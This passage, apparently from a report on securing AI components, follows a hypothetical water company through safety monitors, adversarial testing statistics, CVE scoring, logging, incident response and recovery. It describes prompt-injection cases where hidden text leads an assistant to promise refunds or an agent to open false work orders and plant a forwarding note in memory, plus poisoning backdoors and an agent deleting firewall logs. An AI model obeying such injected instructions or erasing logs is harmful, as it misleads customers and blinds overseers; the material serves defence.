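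*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes such a monitor for cars, whose safety standard ISO 26262 grades functions from A to D, with D the strictest. The paper suggests pairing a learned component in a D-rated function with a monitor verified to a lower grade such as B. This looks optimistic because ISO 26262 normally allows a B-rated part in a D-rated function only if the other part independently reaches B too, which would be difficult for a learned component.

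A monitor also needs a safe state to switch the system to. For a saw, that state is off, but a water network has to stay pressurized. If the pressure drops, dirty groundwater can seep in through leaks, and hydrants may run dry during a fire.

Limits on individual commands are not enough when equipment responds with a delay. Suppose water flows at 1 metre per second through a main 2 km long. A sudden stop changes the pressure by

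density × speed of the pressure wave × change in flow speed = 1,000 × 1,000 × 1 = 1,000,000 pascals

or about 10 bar, which can burst a pipe. This happens if the flow stops within 4 seconds, the time the wave needs to travel to the far end and back. Spreading the stop over a minute reduces the change to about 0.7 bar. A monitor that checked only whether each pump speed was allowed would accept both, so it has to limit the rate of change as well. But if the limits are too tight, the ISO/IEC report warns, the model merely imitates the limiter and brings no benefit.

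If the monitor and the model use the same sensor, one false reading can make both fail. Attackers may also target the monitor directly, as they did with Trisis, malware written for industrial safety controllers. A human supervisor is not always a better backup. In an example from the ISO/IEC report, a driver who cannot see black ice takes over from a self-driving car because it seems to be going needlessly slowly.

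### Advice, automatic shutdown or direct control

The water company could give its pump model three degrees of power.

| | Advice only | Automatic shutdown | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Opens work orders | Stops a pump when its score exceeds 0.8 | Sets pump speeds continuously |
| Worst result of false outputs | Missed failures, wasted inspections | Many pumps stop at once | Burst pipes or loss of pressure |
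| Connection into the control network | None | Stop commands | Constant commands |
| Added requirements | One-way data transfer, drift checks, routine inspections | Limits on simultaneous stops, a running standby pump, a way for operators to cancel | Limits on speed and rate of change, an independent pressure sensor, a conventional backup controller |

With automatic shutdown, the model's false alarms would stop about four healthy pumps a week, roughly two-thirds of all the pumps it stopped. An attacker who could raise the scores could then cut off water as well as waste engineers' time. Automatic shutdown would bring little benefit, because the model predicts failures up to two weeks ahead and an engineer nearly always has time to inspect the pump. For sudden failures, a simple vibration switch at the pump reacts within seconds and needs no model.

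Direct control is more dangerous but easier to justify, because it could save electricity. The company could run the model at the pumping station to avoid sending commands over the network, but it would then have to install every new version there. Each installation should go through the plant's formal change process, with engineering, safety and operational reviews and a full backup beforehand.

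The ISO/IEC report grades uses of AI by how directly safety depends on the AI. The strictest grade applies when a model makes decisions within a safety function, and a lower grade applies when it only affects how often a separate safety function has to act. A model that triggers an automatic shutdown staff rely on to prevent accidents could therefore face stricter requirements than a model that controls equipment directly but has an independent monitor. The design can also affect whether the law treats the model as high-risk.

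For now, the company has good reason to stay with advice only. If it later tried direct control, it would need a requirement like this:

- *Asset:* safe water pressure in the mains.
- *Threat:* through an error or an attack, the model requests harmful pump speeds or stops responding.
- *Measure:* a separate controller with a fixed program limits each speed and how fast it may change. It has its own pressure sensor and switches to conventional control if the pressure leaves the safe range or no request arrives for ten seconds. Engineers can change its program only on site, with a physical key.
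- *Evidence:* a tester connects the real controller to a simulated water network and replaces the model with a program that requests full speed, zero speed and rapid changes between them, or sends nothing. The pressure must stay within the pipes' design limits in all 1,000 runs. Operators also run each station by hand for one day a year.

A model could pass this controller's checks and still waste electricity for months, because the wasteful speeds would all be within the limits. To detect this, the company would have to compare its electricity use with that of similar stations under conventional control.

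## Testing, reporting and repairing flaws in AI components

Suppose the water company learns of two flaws in its email assistant in the same week. The first, in the gateway, is a programming error that lets anyone with a login run operating-system commands on the gateway. The second, in the language model, sometimes leads it to draft a reply promising the sender a refund when an email contains a paragraph that imitates a company notice. An engineer can find the faulty line of code in the gateway, correct it and show that the request that exploited it now fails. No faulty line of code causes the refund flaw, so it is harder to find, report and repair.

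### How testers look for flaws

In a code review, a person or a program checks the source code for errors. A reviewer can read every line, even one that runs only once a year, and would have a good chance of finding the gateway flaw. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, so a review of the assistant covers only the software around the model.

In a penetration test, hired testers attack the running system as an intruder would. They notice dangerous combinations of features and settings that a reviewer may miss, such as a preview function on a gateway that someone has opened to the internet. A break-in proves that a flaw exists, and the testers can usually repeat it.

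In adversarial testing, testers write inputs meant to mislead the model and count how often they succeed. If six of 200 emails with fake notices get the model to promise a refund, the success rate is 3%. Because the serving software draws tokens at random, an email that worked once may fail the next time, and a developer who tries it only once could easily dismiss the report as false.

ETSI recommends independent testers and wants developers to share their findings with the organisations that use their systems. The water company needs those findings because the provider has the resources to test its model against far more attacks than a customer can.

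### What a test without a successful attack proves

If each attack succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all of *n* attacks fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate still compatible with a clean test, the tester sets this chance to 5%. For 300 attacks:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If none of 300 attacks succeeds, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of attacks gives nearly the same answer. A single success would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

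An attacker who can keep trying is likely to succeed eventually, even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success. Over 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

| Attacks in the test, all unsuccessful | Upper bound per attack | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99% |
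| 3,000 | 0.10% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.010% | 5% |

Limits on attempts therefore matter as much as the rate. With the assistant's limit of five emails per address per day, someone with one address needs 100 days to make 500 attempts, and someone with 20 addresses needs five days.

These bounds are optimistic because real attempts are not independent draws from the tester's collection. If the 300 test emails are variations on 30 ideas, the tester may learn little more from them than from 30 emails, and the bound is then closer to 9.5%. A rate of 1% could also mean either that every wording works one time in 100 or that one wording in 100 works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds that wording can reuse it and share it with others.

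Attackers also learn from their failures. In the adaptive-attack study of prompt injection, several defences that had stopped nearly all known attacks failed against most attacks adapted to them. A test report should therefore state how much the testers knew and how long they tried, as well as the attack success rate. For example, knowing that two testers who understood the design tried for three days without success is more useful for judging the risk from a determined attacker than knowing that 0 of 300 attacks succeeded.

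### Naming and scoring a flaw

Once testers have confirmed the gateway flaw, the gateway's developer can request a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier. For example, CVE-2026-42271 identifies the LiteLLM flaw that let logged-in users run commands. CVE numbering authorities, many of which are software makers, assign the identifiers. Each CVE record names the product and the affected versions, so a company can search its software inventory for them.

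An identifier does not indicate urgency. A separate system, CVSS, rates severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, which is still common, the rater picks a value for each of several attributes, and a formula combines them. The gateway flaw is reachable over a network (0.85), easy to exploit (0.77), requires an ordinary login (0.62) and needs no help from another user (0.85). It also threatens confidentiality, integrity and availability fully (0.56 each):

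exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

The sum is 8.71, and CVSS rounds up to 8.8.

Raters can disagree about the attributes, which is why EchoLeak has two scores. The refund flaw fits the system even less well, because CVSS has no attribute for an attack that works 3% of the time. The rater has to call the attack either easy or difficult, which gives a score of 4.3 or 3.1. Neither score shows how many refunds the company might promise.

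Language models can help score flaws but tend to exaggerate their severity. At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), Erick Galinkin of Nvidia said that models may give more useful ratings when they assess each attribute against its definition than when they produce a score directly.

### Which AI flaws get an identifier

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. Roughly 2,000 of them (about 1.57%) were relevant to AI, and two-thirds of those concerned traditional flaws.

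| Flaw | CVE identifier? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An inference server runs an attacker's code | Yes | Particular versions have the error, and an update removes it |
| A product's design lets an injection leak data | Often | The developer can change the product |
| Someone planted a backdoor in one published weights file | Possibly | Users can identify the file and stop using it |
| Small changes to inputs fool most models of a kind | No | No single product is at fault, and no update removes the weakness |

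Some prompt injection flaws can be recorded and fixed like other software flaws. A record listed by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident centre, covers a prompt injection flaw in GitLab, a software development platform. The flaw affects versions from 16.0 until the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2, and customers can respond by installing an update. The official catalogue of weakness types also has an entry for prompt injection, listed by CIRCL as *CWE 1427*, which traces it to applications that do not distinguish trusted input from untrusted input.

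NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* proposes two tests for a flaw in a model: whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that breaches security, and whether the problem is specific to this model, so that an identifier would help users fix it. NVIDIA argues that evasion, extraction and membership inference almost never meet these tests, since the model is calculating as designed and the application should control access to it. The one exception it considers is deliberate poisoning, which can leave a reproducible backdoor in a particular file.

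The CVE Program's working group on AI had drafted guidance covering unsafe model loading and prompt injection by October 2025, and stressed that most problems arise in applications (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and other model behaviour from its CVE policy and sends such reports to separate channels.

This is a reasonable use of CVE, because an identifier without a fix or an affected version would give customers nothing to act on. But customers would also want to know if the refund flaw is much worse in one version of the language model than in the next, and they won't find that in any public record. The water company can report the flaw to the provider, but it also has to keep its own list of known weaknesses, with the emails that demonstrate them.

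OWASP, a non-profit for software security, is developing a severity score for AI agents called AIVSS. Version 0.8 appeared in March 2026. It starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds factors such as how independently an agent acts and which tools it can use, according to the summary *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*. The same injection would then count as more severe in the staff assistant, which can open work orders, than in the email assistant, whose model has no tools. CVSS already lets a company adjust a score to its own environment, but it has no field for autonomy. AIVSS would not help with the pump model, which is not an agent.

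### Five ways to repair a flaw

| Repair | What it changes | Typical time | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code patch | One faulty function | Hours to weeks | Another route to the same error stays open |
| Retraining | Potentially every output of the model | Minutes for the pump model, weeks for a large language model | The model resists only known attacks, or gets worse at something else |
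| Filtering | Which inputs or outputs pass | Hours | Attackers reword their text, and honest messages get stuck |
| Rollback | The whole program or model | Minutes | Older flaws return |
| Removing access | What the model can read or do | Minutes | Users lose a function |

To fix the gateway flaw, the company installs the patch, and a tester repeats the attack. If the gateway refuses the request, attackers can no longer use this route.

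The company cannot retrain the provider's model to fix the refund flaw, but it can change the software around the model, for example to highlight promises in drafts. Anthropic similarly restricted the page-fetching tool in Claude's chat assistant to stop a leak of personal details. Such a fix works even if the model can still be misled.

Rollback helps only if the earlier version did not have the flaw. If a contractor has been entering false repair records since June, every pump model trained since then may be affected, and the company has to go back to the last version trained before June. It also needs to remove the false records, or the next retraining will bring the problem back.

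If the provider says it has fixed the refund flaw, the tester can send the 200 emails again. If the model still promised refunds at the old rate of 3%, the chance of seeing no such promise would be 0.2%, so a clean result would be good evidence of an improvement. That result would be much weaker evidence if the provider had trained the model on those emails, since the model might have learned to resist only them. The tester should therefore keep some attacks secret and write new ones after each repair.

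### Repairs that fail or do damage

Retraining a model to fix a flaw may change any of its weights, and therefore its answers to questions unrelated to the flaw. A programmer can usually see which functions an ordinary patch changes. Ordinary patches can fail too, as SGLang's fix for the ShadowMQ flaw did. It was still incomplete when the flaw became public.

In experiments described earlier, MetaSecAlign's training against injections did not withstand adaptive attacks, and adversarial training reduced image classifiers' normal accuracy. In the experiment with handwritten digits, adding clean data to a poisoned training set spread the backdoor instead of removing it.

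An overall score can hide such damage, which software developers call a regression. Suppose the old pump model caught 90 of 100 recorded failures and the retrained one catches 92. A case-by-case comparison might show that the new model catches seven failures the old one missed but misses five that the old one caught, all on pumps of the same make. Some such changes occur by chance at every retraining, but five on one make deserve an explanation. Before releasing a new model, the company could require an engineer to examine every failure that the old model caught and the new one misses.

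### Hosted models that change

The provider of the assistant's language model may replace the weights, filters or hidden instructions without changing the model's name. It may also fix security flaws without telling customers. OpenAI, for example, generally does not reserve CVE identifiers for flaws on its own servers, because customers have nothing to install. Such fixes can still invalidate a customer's earlier test results.

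If the provider offers version pinning, the company can reduce this problem by having its software request one dated version of the model instead of the newest. This is weaker than pinning a package because the company never receives the weights, so it cannot compute their hash and has to trust that the name still refers to the same model. The provider will also withdraw the version eventually. Until then, the pinned model keeps its flaws as well as its strengths, so the company should test each new version when it is released rather than wait until the old one is about to be withdrawn.

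The company can also check for silent changes to the model. Each week, a program draws 200 emails at random from a large stored collection and has the model label each one by topic. If the model normally gets 1% wrong and the alarm is set at six or more errors, there will be a little less than one false alarm a year on average. If the error rate rises to 5%, each weekly test has a 94% chance of raising the alarm. The test would probably miss a narrower change, such as a new weakness to one style of fake notice, so the company should also run its stored attacks every week.

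### AI that finds flaws faster

AI models that find and exploit software flaws threaten the conventional parts of an AI component, such as its gateway, inference server and packages. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. A June 2026 review by the AI research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, distinguishes finding a flaw from building an exploit, which is an input or program that takes advantage of the flaw.

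There was strong evidence that Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws. On an index of about 15 benchmarks, it was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval three to 13 months). It was less clear whether the model was also better at finding flaws. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of high and critical CVEs exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so part of the rise may come from more searching. In the code library curl, which other AI tools had reportedly already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, defenders would need to patch much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

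Notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high and critical CVEs in June, roughly 3.5 times the record before Mythos (Emberson, 2026, *Disclosed CVEs*). This ratio is approximate because severity ratings change after publication, and Epoch AI (2026) later revised the earlier record upwards. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued at the CVE forum against treating the growth in disclosures as a catastrophe, since only a small share of published flaws ever needs urgent action.

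The speed of attacks on that small share is a bigger concern. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an investment firm's newsletter, describes one person who used several hundred AI agents against a print-management server. The agents wrote exploits for two flaws that had been public for four days, and broke into the first victim less than four hours after starting. The campaign reached 395 organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. It used a cheap model with openly available weights, so restricting access to the strongest models would not have prevented it.

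Organisations patch flaws much more slowly than attackers exploit them. In the security company Rapid7's data for the third quarter of 2026, 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026). Yet Moody's found that organisations take a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Poireault, 2026). The two studies may count differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

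AI can also write patches. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the CVE forum that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes under discussion needed no human changes. Someone still has to identify the other 20%. Many participants described a surge in reports, some ten times as many as before, including polished ones about flaws that did not exist. Sorting them takes time that developers could spend on repairs.

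The CVE Program has responded with a six-month pilot that lets leading AI companies assign identifiers to flaws they find in other people's products. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* requires reproducible evidence, a check by a person and, where feasible, a proposed fix. If the product's maker is not a numbering authority, the AI company may publish a record after 72 hours unless another authority has done so. That could leave a small developer little time to prepare a patch, although the pilot also requires a process for coordinating disclosure. In August the CVE board asked for a small group to review how to handle scope, duplicates and credit, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026).

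The water company waits 14 days before it installs a new package release, which protects it against malicious releases such as LiteLLM 1.107.0. But attacks have become faster, and waiting that long to install a security fix would leave the company exposed during the week in which most exploitation begins. The company therefore has to use its existing exception for urgent fixes as the normal route for security fixes to any component that outsiders can reach. An attacker could disguise a malicious release as a security fix, so the two employees who approve each fix should check that the CVE record lists that version and try it first on an isolated machine.

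Coker (2026) reports in *Security Teams Must Shift from Patching to Mitigation in the AI Era* that Dick O'Brien of the security company Symantec advises companies to assume that attackers will exploit a flaw before it is patched. This advice suits pump controllers, which may get one update a year and rely on closed networks for protection between updates. The assistant is easier to protect because the company can switch it off for a day and have employees answer the emails.

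- *Asset:* the gateway, the pump model's server and the software on both.
- *Threat:* an attacker exploits a newly published flaw before the company has installed the fix.
- *Measure:* a program compares new CVE records with the software inventory every hour. If a flaw affects a component that outsiders can reach, the company installs the fix, blocks the affected function or disconnects the component within 24 hours.
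- *Evidence:* twice a year, without warning, a tester adds an invented CVE record for an installed package to the program's feed. The alert must reach the person on duty within two hours, and a tester must find the function blocked or the component disconnected within 24.

The drill uses an invented flaw with no fix, so it tests whether the company can protect itself without one. It does not cover the refund flaw, which will never appear in the feed.

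## Logging, attack detection and recovery

The water company depends on its own logs to notice an attack on the refund flaw in its email assistant and to work out afterwards what happened.

### What to record

Suppose a repair crew shuts off the water in a street because of a work order that nobody remembers requesting. The order came from the staff assistant, the AI agent that searches internal documents and opens work orders. The order is in Berg's name, but Berg had only asked for a summary of last week's inspections. Investigators suspect that a hidden instruction in one of the documents caused the assistant to open the order.

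| Record | Why the investigators need it |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | The provider may have changed the model that day |
| Version of the standing instructions | An employee or an intruder may have edited them |
| Berg's request and every retrieved passage, with the document's version | One passage may contain the injection, and the attacker may have removed it since |
| The model's full output | It shows what the model generated before other software changed or blocked it |
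| Tool calls, with inputs, results and refusals | They show what the assistant did and what it tried to do |
| The employee, the assistant and the ID of the token | They show whose rights the assistant used |
| Approvals, with the time and the text on the screen | The approver may have seen only part of the action |

The log should contain the token's ID but never the token itself, because anyone who read the log could use the token. All entries for one request should share a number, so that investigators can match records from different servers.

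Two draft standards cover such logs. ISO/IEC 24970, which CEN-CENELEC circulated for comment in November 2025, describes an entry as usually containing a time, source, event type, severity and the data itself. Entries should follow the order of events where feasible. In Berg's case, that order would show whether the assistant read the suspicious document before or after it opened the work order. The draft also covers failed operations, retries and recovery steps, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by VDE, the German electrical engineering association.

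The other draft, prEN 18229-1, is CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*. It considers a system traceable under the EU AI Act if someone can use the automatic logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning, well enough to verify that it stayed within its intended purpose. It also counts the absence of an expected change as an event. For example, if the pump model produces no score for a pump at 10:42, the software should record the gap.

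*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard supplies the technical foundation and the European standard connects it to the law. In June 2026, the international standard had reached its final draft and the European standard was open for comment. CEN lists May 2027 as the European standard's publication date.

The pump model's log gains 576,000 scores a day but is cheap to store, because at 100 bytes each they come to about 21 GB a year. Agents' logs are harder to manage because they contain long, repetitive texts, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn. The company can store each document version once and put only its hash in the log entries.

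The assistant must not be able to change the log. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an agent has broad access to company computers so that it can install updates. Someone asks it to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and it deletes them. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and having a person approve every request to delete a log. The gateway, the document store and the work-order server should write the entries instead of the assistant, because a model's account of its own actions may be wrong.

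### Why a replay may fail

Investigators can easily replay an incident in the pump model because the same weights and readings give the same score. A different score means someone has altered the model, the log or the surrounding code.

A language model may act differently when given the same prompt again. The agencies attribute this to random variation in the model, differences in the rest of its input, and changes in its surroundings. In Berg's case, the search might now return different passages, or the provider might have replaced the model. Investigators should therefore give the model the logged passages and tool results instead of letting it fetch new ones. They should also disconnect the real tools so that a successful replay doesn't open another false work order.

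Even then, results vary randomly between replays. If the hidden instruction works 3% of the time, a single replay has a 97% chance of failing to reproduce the attack. With 100 replays, the chance of at least one success is about 95%. A success shows that the document can cause such a work order, but only the original log can show that the assistant had read the document that day.

### Privacy and retention

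The email assistant's log contains customers' messages and account data, so it is also a target. Deleting the log early protects customers but destroys evidence that investigators may need, since attacks are often discovered late. In the Drift case, attackers had access to Salesloft's development platform from March 2025 but did not start exporting customer data until August.

If a system could cause irreversible harm, CEN's draft standard would require the system's logs to be kept until someone can identify the harm and its cause. According to VDE, the ISO/IEC draft reserves long-term storage for logs that regulation or law requires.

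The water company could keep full texts for 90 days and a reduced log of times, versions, tool names, identities and a hash of each email for two years. If an employee finds a malicious email a year later, the company can compute its hash and look up which requests included it, though this finds only exact copies. The hash must use a secret key, because otherwise anyone with the log could hash every possible phone number and find the matches. When the company suspects an incident, it should stop all scheduled deletion immediately.

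### Signals of an attack

An attacker will probably need several attempts before an injection works, so David C suggests watching for failed tool calls, which could reveal an attack early. For the staff assistant, these include rejected requests to open files in the document store and work orders with impossible valve numbers. Models also make such mistakes without an attacker, so a single failure is weak evidence of an attack.

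Other signals rarely cause false alarms. The email assistant's server needs to connect to only three destinations, so an attempt to reach a fourth deserves immediate attention. The company can also create such signals, for example by putting a decoy password in an internal document and raising an alarm whenever someone tries to log in with it.

Unusual queries are harder to interpret. If the staff assistant normally retrieves 50 passages a day for Berg and suddenly retrieves 2,000, a thief may be using the account, or Berg may be writing an annual report.

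ETSI recommends analysing logs for gradual changes too, since these can come from data poisoning as well as ordinary drift. Comparing inputs with outputs helps tell the causes apart. If the pumps' readings and scores both change, cold weather or new pumps may be the reason. If the readings look unchanged but the scores fall, the model or its software has probably changed. These comparisons would not reveal an attack on a single pump.

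Many companies already have a SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects records from many machines and searches them for suspicious combinations. The AI component should also report to this system. A report can be as short as "document store refused the assistant acting for Berg", while the full text stays in the protected log. The SIEM can then connect this refusal with a login to Berg's account from another country ten minutes earlier, which someone watching only the assistant would not see.

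### Ten attacks among 100,000 requests

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a large bank's assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 10 are attacks. A detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other requests:

true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

Only about one alarm in 100 is real. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the bank needs 84 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time employees. They would probably soon start dismissing alarms without reading them.

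Requiring a second signal reduces false alarms. Suppose 80% of attacks and 2% of other requests cause a failed tool call, independently of whether the detector flags them. An alarm that requires both signals then catches 10 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 7.9 attacks and raises 99,990 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 20 false alarms.

The bank can also narrow the scope. Suppose only 5,000 requests a day involve a sensitive tool, such as one that makes payments, and these include nine of the ten attacks.

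| The alarm requires | Attacks caught per day | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| The detector and a failed tool call | 7.9 | 20 | 28% |
| The detector and a sensitive tool | 8.9 | 50 | 15% |
| All three | 7.1 | 1 | 88% |

The last rule misses about three attacks a day, while the first misses one every ten days. The bank can use both rules, with a simple automatic response whenever the detector flags a request, such as answering it without tools, and an alert to a person only when all three conditions hold.

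These figures hold only if the two signals are independent. If long, confusing requests often trigger both, perhaps 30% of the detector's false alarms will also have a failed tool call. The second rule would then raise 300 false alarms a day instead of 20.

Counting flags per sender also works, because attackers repeat themselves. Suppose the bank has 20,000 users who each send five requests a day, and it raises an alarm when the detector flags three requests from one user in a day. If false flags occur independently, honest users trigger about one alarm every five days across the whole bank. The rule misses attackers who succeed within two attempts or use a new account each time.

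The water company's email assistant handles so few emails that it can do without such rules.

### Containing an attack

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, divides incident handling into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also suit companies that deploy them. It covers incidents in which an agent does something significant that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to do. Berg's case would fall outside this definition if a hidden instruction caused the false work order, but the responders cannot know that at first, and their first steps are the same either way.

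Hengesbaugh (2026) argues in *Thought for the week* that few organisations have adapted their incident plans to AI. NIST last revised its general guide to incident response in 2025 and may update it for AI. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) asks which real incidents would justify such an update. ETSI already requires developers and operators to write, test and maintain incident and recovery plans for their AI systems.

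For the staff assistant, such a plan could begin like this:

1. Copy the logs, the search index and the assistant's other stored data.
2. Revoke the refresh tokens and block the assistant at the document store and the work-order server. Without the block, access tokens that the company has already issued could work for up to 15 more minutes.
3. Disable the tools. If the assistant is changing things, the tools that write come first. If data is leaking, the tools that read and send come first.
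4. Continue without the model. Employees search for documents and open work orders themselves.

The company should practise the last step for each AI component. If an employee needs five minutes per email, 600 emails a day take 50 hours, so the company needs six or seven people it can reassign. The pump model is easier to replace temporarily, because the fixed vibration limit and routine inspections continue without it.

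The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Automatic restriction is faster than waiting for a person to act, but an attacker could trigger it to stop the agent. Automatic responses should therefore remove only the riskiest permissions.

LiteLLM's October 2026 response to a malicious release of its package shows why users need to revoke stolen credentials immediately. The attacker was already testing stolen cloud accounts less than three hours after LiteLLM had the release frozen. Uninstalling the package alone would have removed the malware but left the attacker with working keys.

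### Restoring a system without reinfecting it

ETSI recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state. For an AI component, that state includes the model, standing instructions, search index, tool list, permissions and any memory, since all of these affect its behaviour. Memory here means notes that an agent saves in one conversation and reads in later ones.

Restoring only some of these may let the attack return. Suppose the staff assistant has a memory, and on March 3 an attacker puts a document with a hidden instruction in the document store. On March 10 the assistant reads the document and saves a note in its memory that every work order should also go to an outside address. The company discovers this on March 20.

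Restoring the model and the standing instructions changes nothing, because the attacker never touched them. Restoring the index from March 1 removes the document only until the next nightly update adds it again. Deleting the document as well still leaves the note in memory, where the assistant reads it in the next conversation. The assistant may also have copied the attacker's instruction into work orders, which are indexed too.

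The company therefore has to stop the assistant and the nightly update before it cleans anything. It can then use the logs to trace the instruction:

1. List all requests in which the model received the malicious document.
2. List every note, work order or other text that the assistant wrote during those requests.
3. List all requests in which the model received any of those texts, and repeat step 2 for them.
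4. Stop when the lists no longer grow.

Most of the texts on the final list will be harmless, since the assistant will not have copied the instruction every time. The company can delete the notes without checking them, but an employee has to check the work orders because some describe real repairs. The company then rebuilds the index from the cleaned documents. An employee who asks another AI assistant to summarise the logs should give it no tools, because the logs also contain the malicious text.

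False repair records left in the training data can reinfect the pump model in the same way. Ordinary computers have a similar problem. After Binance replaced an engineer's infected computer, the attackers reportedly got back to the engineer through a colleague. One of the ten practices from NIST, NSA and CISA is to verify and strengthen containment before an agent resumes work.

The company can test its logs and its recovery together:

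- *Asset:* the documents and work orders that the staff assistant can reach.
- *Threat:* a hidden instruction spreads from one document to the index, the memory and new work orders.
- *Measure:* the servers around the assistant log every request, and each stored note carries the number of the request that created it. One switch blocks the assistant at every server.
- *Evidence:* twice a year, a tester plants a document that contains a code word, has the assistant retrieve it and copies the word into three notes under that request's number. The tester then gives the response team only the number of one later request that included a note. The switch must work within one minute, and the team must find the document and all three notes from the logs within four hours. After the restoration and two nightly updates, the tester sends 100 requests that would previously have retrieved the code word.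 It must not appear in the model's input.

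## Which security standards carry over to AI and which fail

In November 2020, the German standards bodies DIN and DKE published their roadmap for AI standards, the work of about 300 experts. They described AI systems as special IT systems to which the basic principles of information security apply "without restriction". But they found many existing security standards for different industries, so manufacturers, customers and regulators might not be working from the same ones. None of these standards yet dealt with the special features of AI.

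DIN and DKE therefore asked for an "umbrella standard". According to DIN's *Recommendations for action of the Standardization Roadmap AI*, it would bundle the existing standards and test procedures for IT systems, add the AI aspects, and leave other topics to subordinate standards. Companies could keep their established procedures and get a certificate that also covered AI.

No umbrella standard for AI security has appeared. In the roadmap's second edition, from December 2022, DIN and DKE reported on the 78 needs they had listed in the first. Of these, 46 called for work on standards. Existing projects or standards covered 20, committees started new projects for 15, and 11 stayed open, partly because the committees lacked AI experts. The ISO/IEC 27001 family of standards took over the security controls and risk assessment. The second edition's six main recommendations include a certification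 programme for trustworthy AI but no umbrella standard.

The experts of 2020 were right about most of an AI system, since the water company's gateway, database and servers need the same protection as any others. But each conventional control depends on an assumption that may no longer hold when the control is applied to the model itself.

### Seven controls and what they assume

The codes in the table refer to NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of more than a thousand security controls and refinements that US federal agencies must use.

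| Control | What it assumes | For a learned component |
|---|---|---|
| Access control (AC-3, AC-6) | Something other than the requesting program decides what it may do | Holds, if ordinary software decides and not the model |
| Encryption (SC-8, SC-28) | Only someone with the key can learn the content | Holds for files and connections, fails against leaks through the model's outputs |
| Asset inventory (CM-8) | A list of hardware and software describes the system | Needs adapting: datasets, weights, standing instructions and hosted models belong on the list |
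| Input validation (SI-10) | Developers can describe valid inputs in advance | Needs adapting for sensor readings, fails for free text |
| Code review (SA-11) | A reviewer can read the rules that the program follows | Holds for the surrounding code, fails for the weights |
| Patching (SI-2) | A flaw has a place in the code, and a fix leaves the rest alone | Needs adapting: retraining can change any output, so testers have to start again |
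| Certification of a fixed version (Common Criteria) | Customers run the version that the evaluators tested | Fails once the owner retrains the model or a provider replaces it |

Security controls carry over well to AI if, like database permissions, they work from outside the model and do not depend on what it has learned. Controls fail when they require someone to read the model's rules or predict its behaviour for every input.

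Encryption carries over only partly because a model normally has to work on decrypted data. Homomorphic encryption allows some calculations on encrypted data, but DIN and DKE considered it too computationally demanding for many uses. It also would not stop membership inference, which needs only the model's answers.

Mathematical proofs can partly substitute for code review. Engineers can translate a neural network into logical formulas or linear equations and try to prove that no input within a certain range produces a wrong output. For the linear pump model, the formula for the largest possible shift in the score is enough. DIN and DKE warned that such proofs need an extreme amount of computation for larger networks.

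ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known security standard, carries over to AI almost unchanged. It requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls, check that they work and correct what does not. These steps apply even when no programmer wrote the software by hand. But certification covers only how an organisation manages security, so a certified supplier can still deliver a model with a backdoor.

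SP 800-53 carries over control by control, as the table shows.

Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408) fits learned components worst. Independent evaluators examine one version of one product, at one of seven levels of assurance. At the higher levels they also read source code, but they would learn little about a model from it. If evaluating the pump model took six months, the company would have retrained it twice by the time the certificate arrived. The company could benefit more from certifying a part that rarely changes, such as the fixed-program controller that would limit pump speeds if the company ever let a model set them.

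### ETSI's 13 principles

ETSI adopted its standard for AI security, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish it as a national standard and withdraw any that conflicted with it. The standard covers a system's whole life, with four principles for design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for the end of its life. The principles are divided into 72 provisions, of which 49 contain a requirement ("shall") and 23 contain only recommendations ("should").

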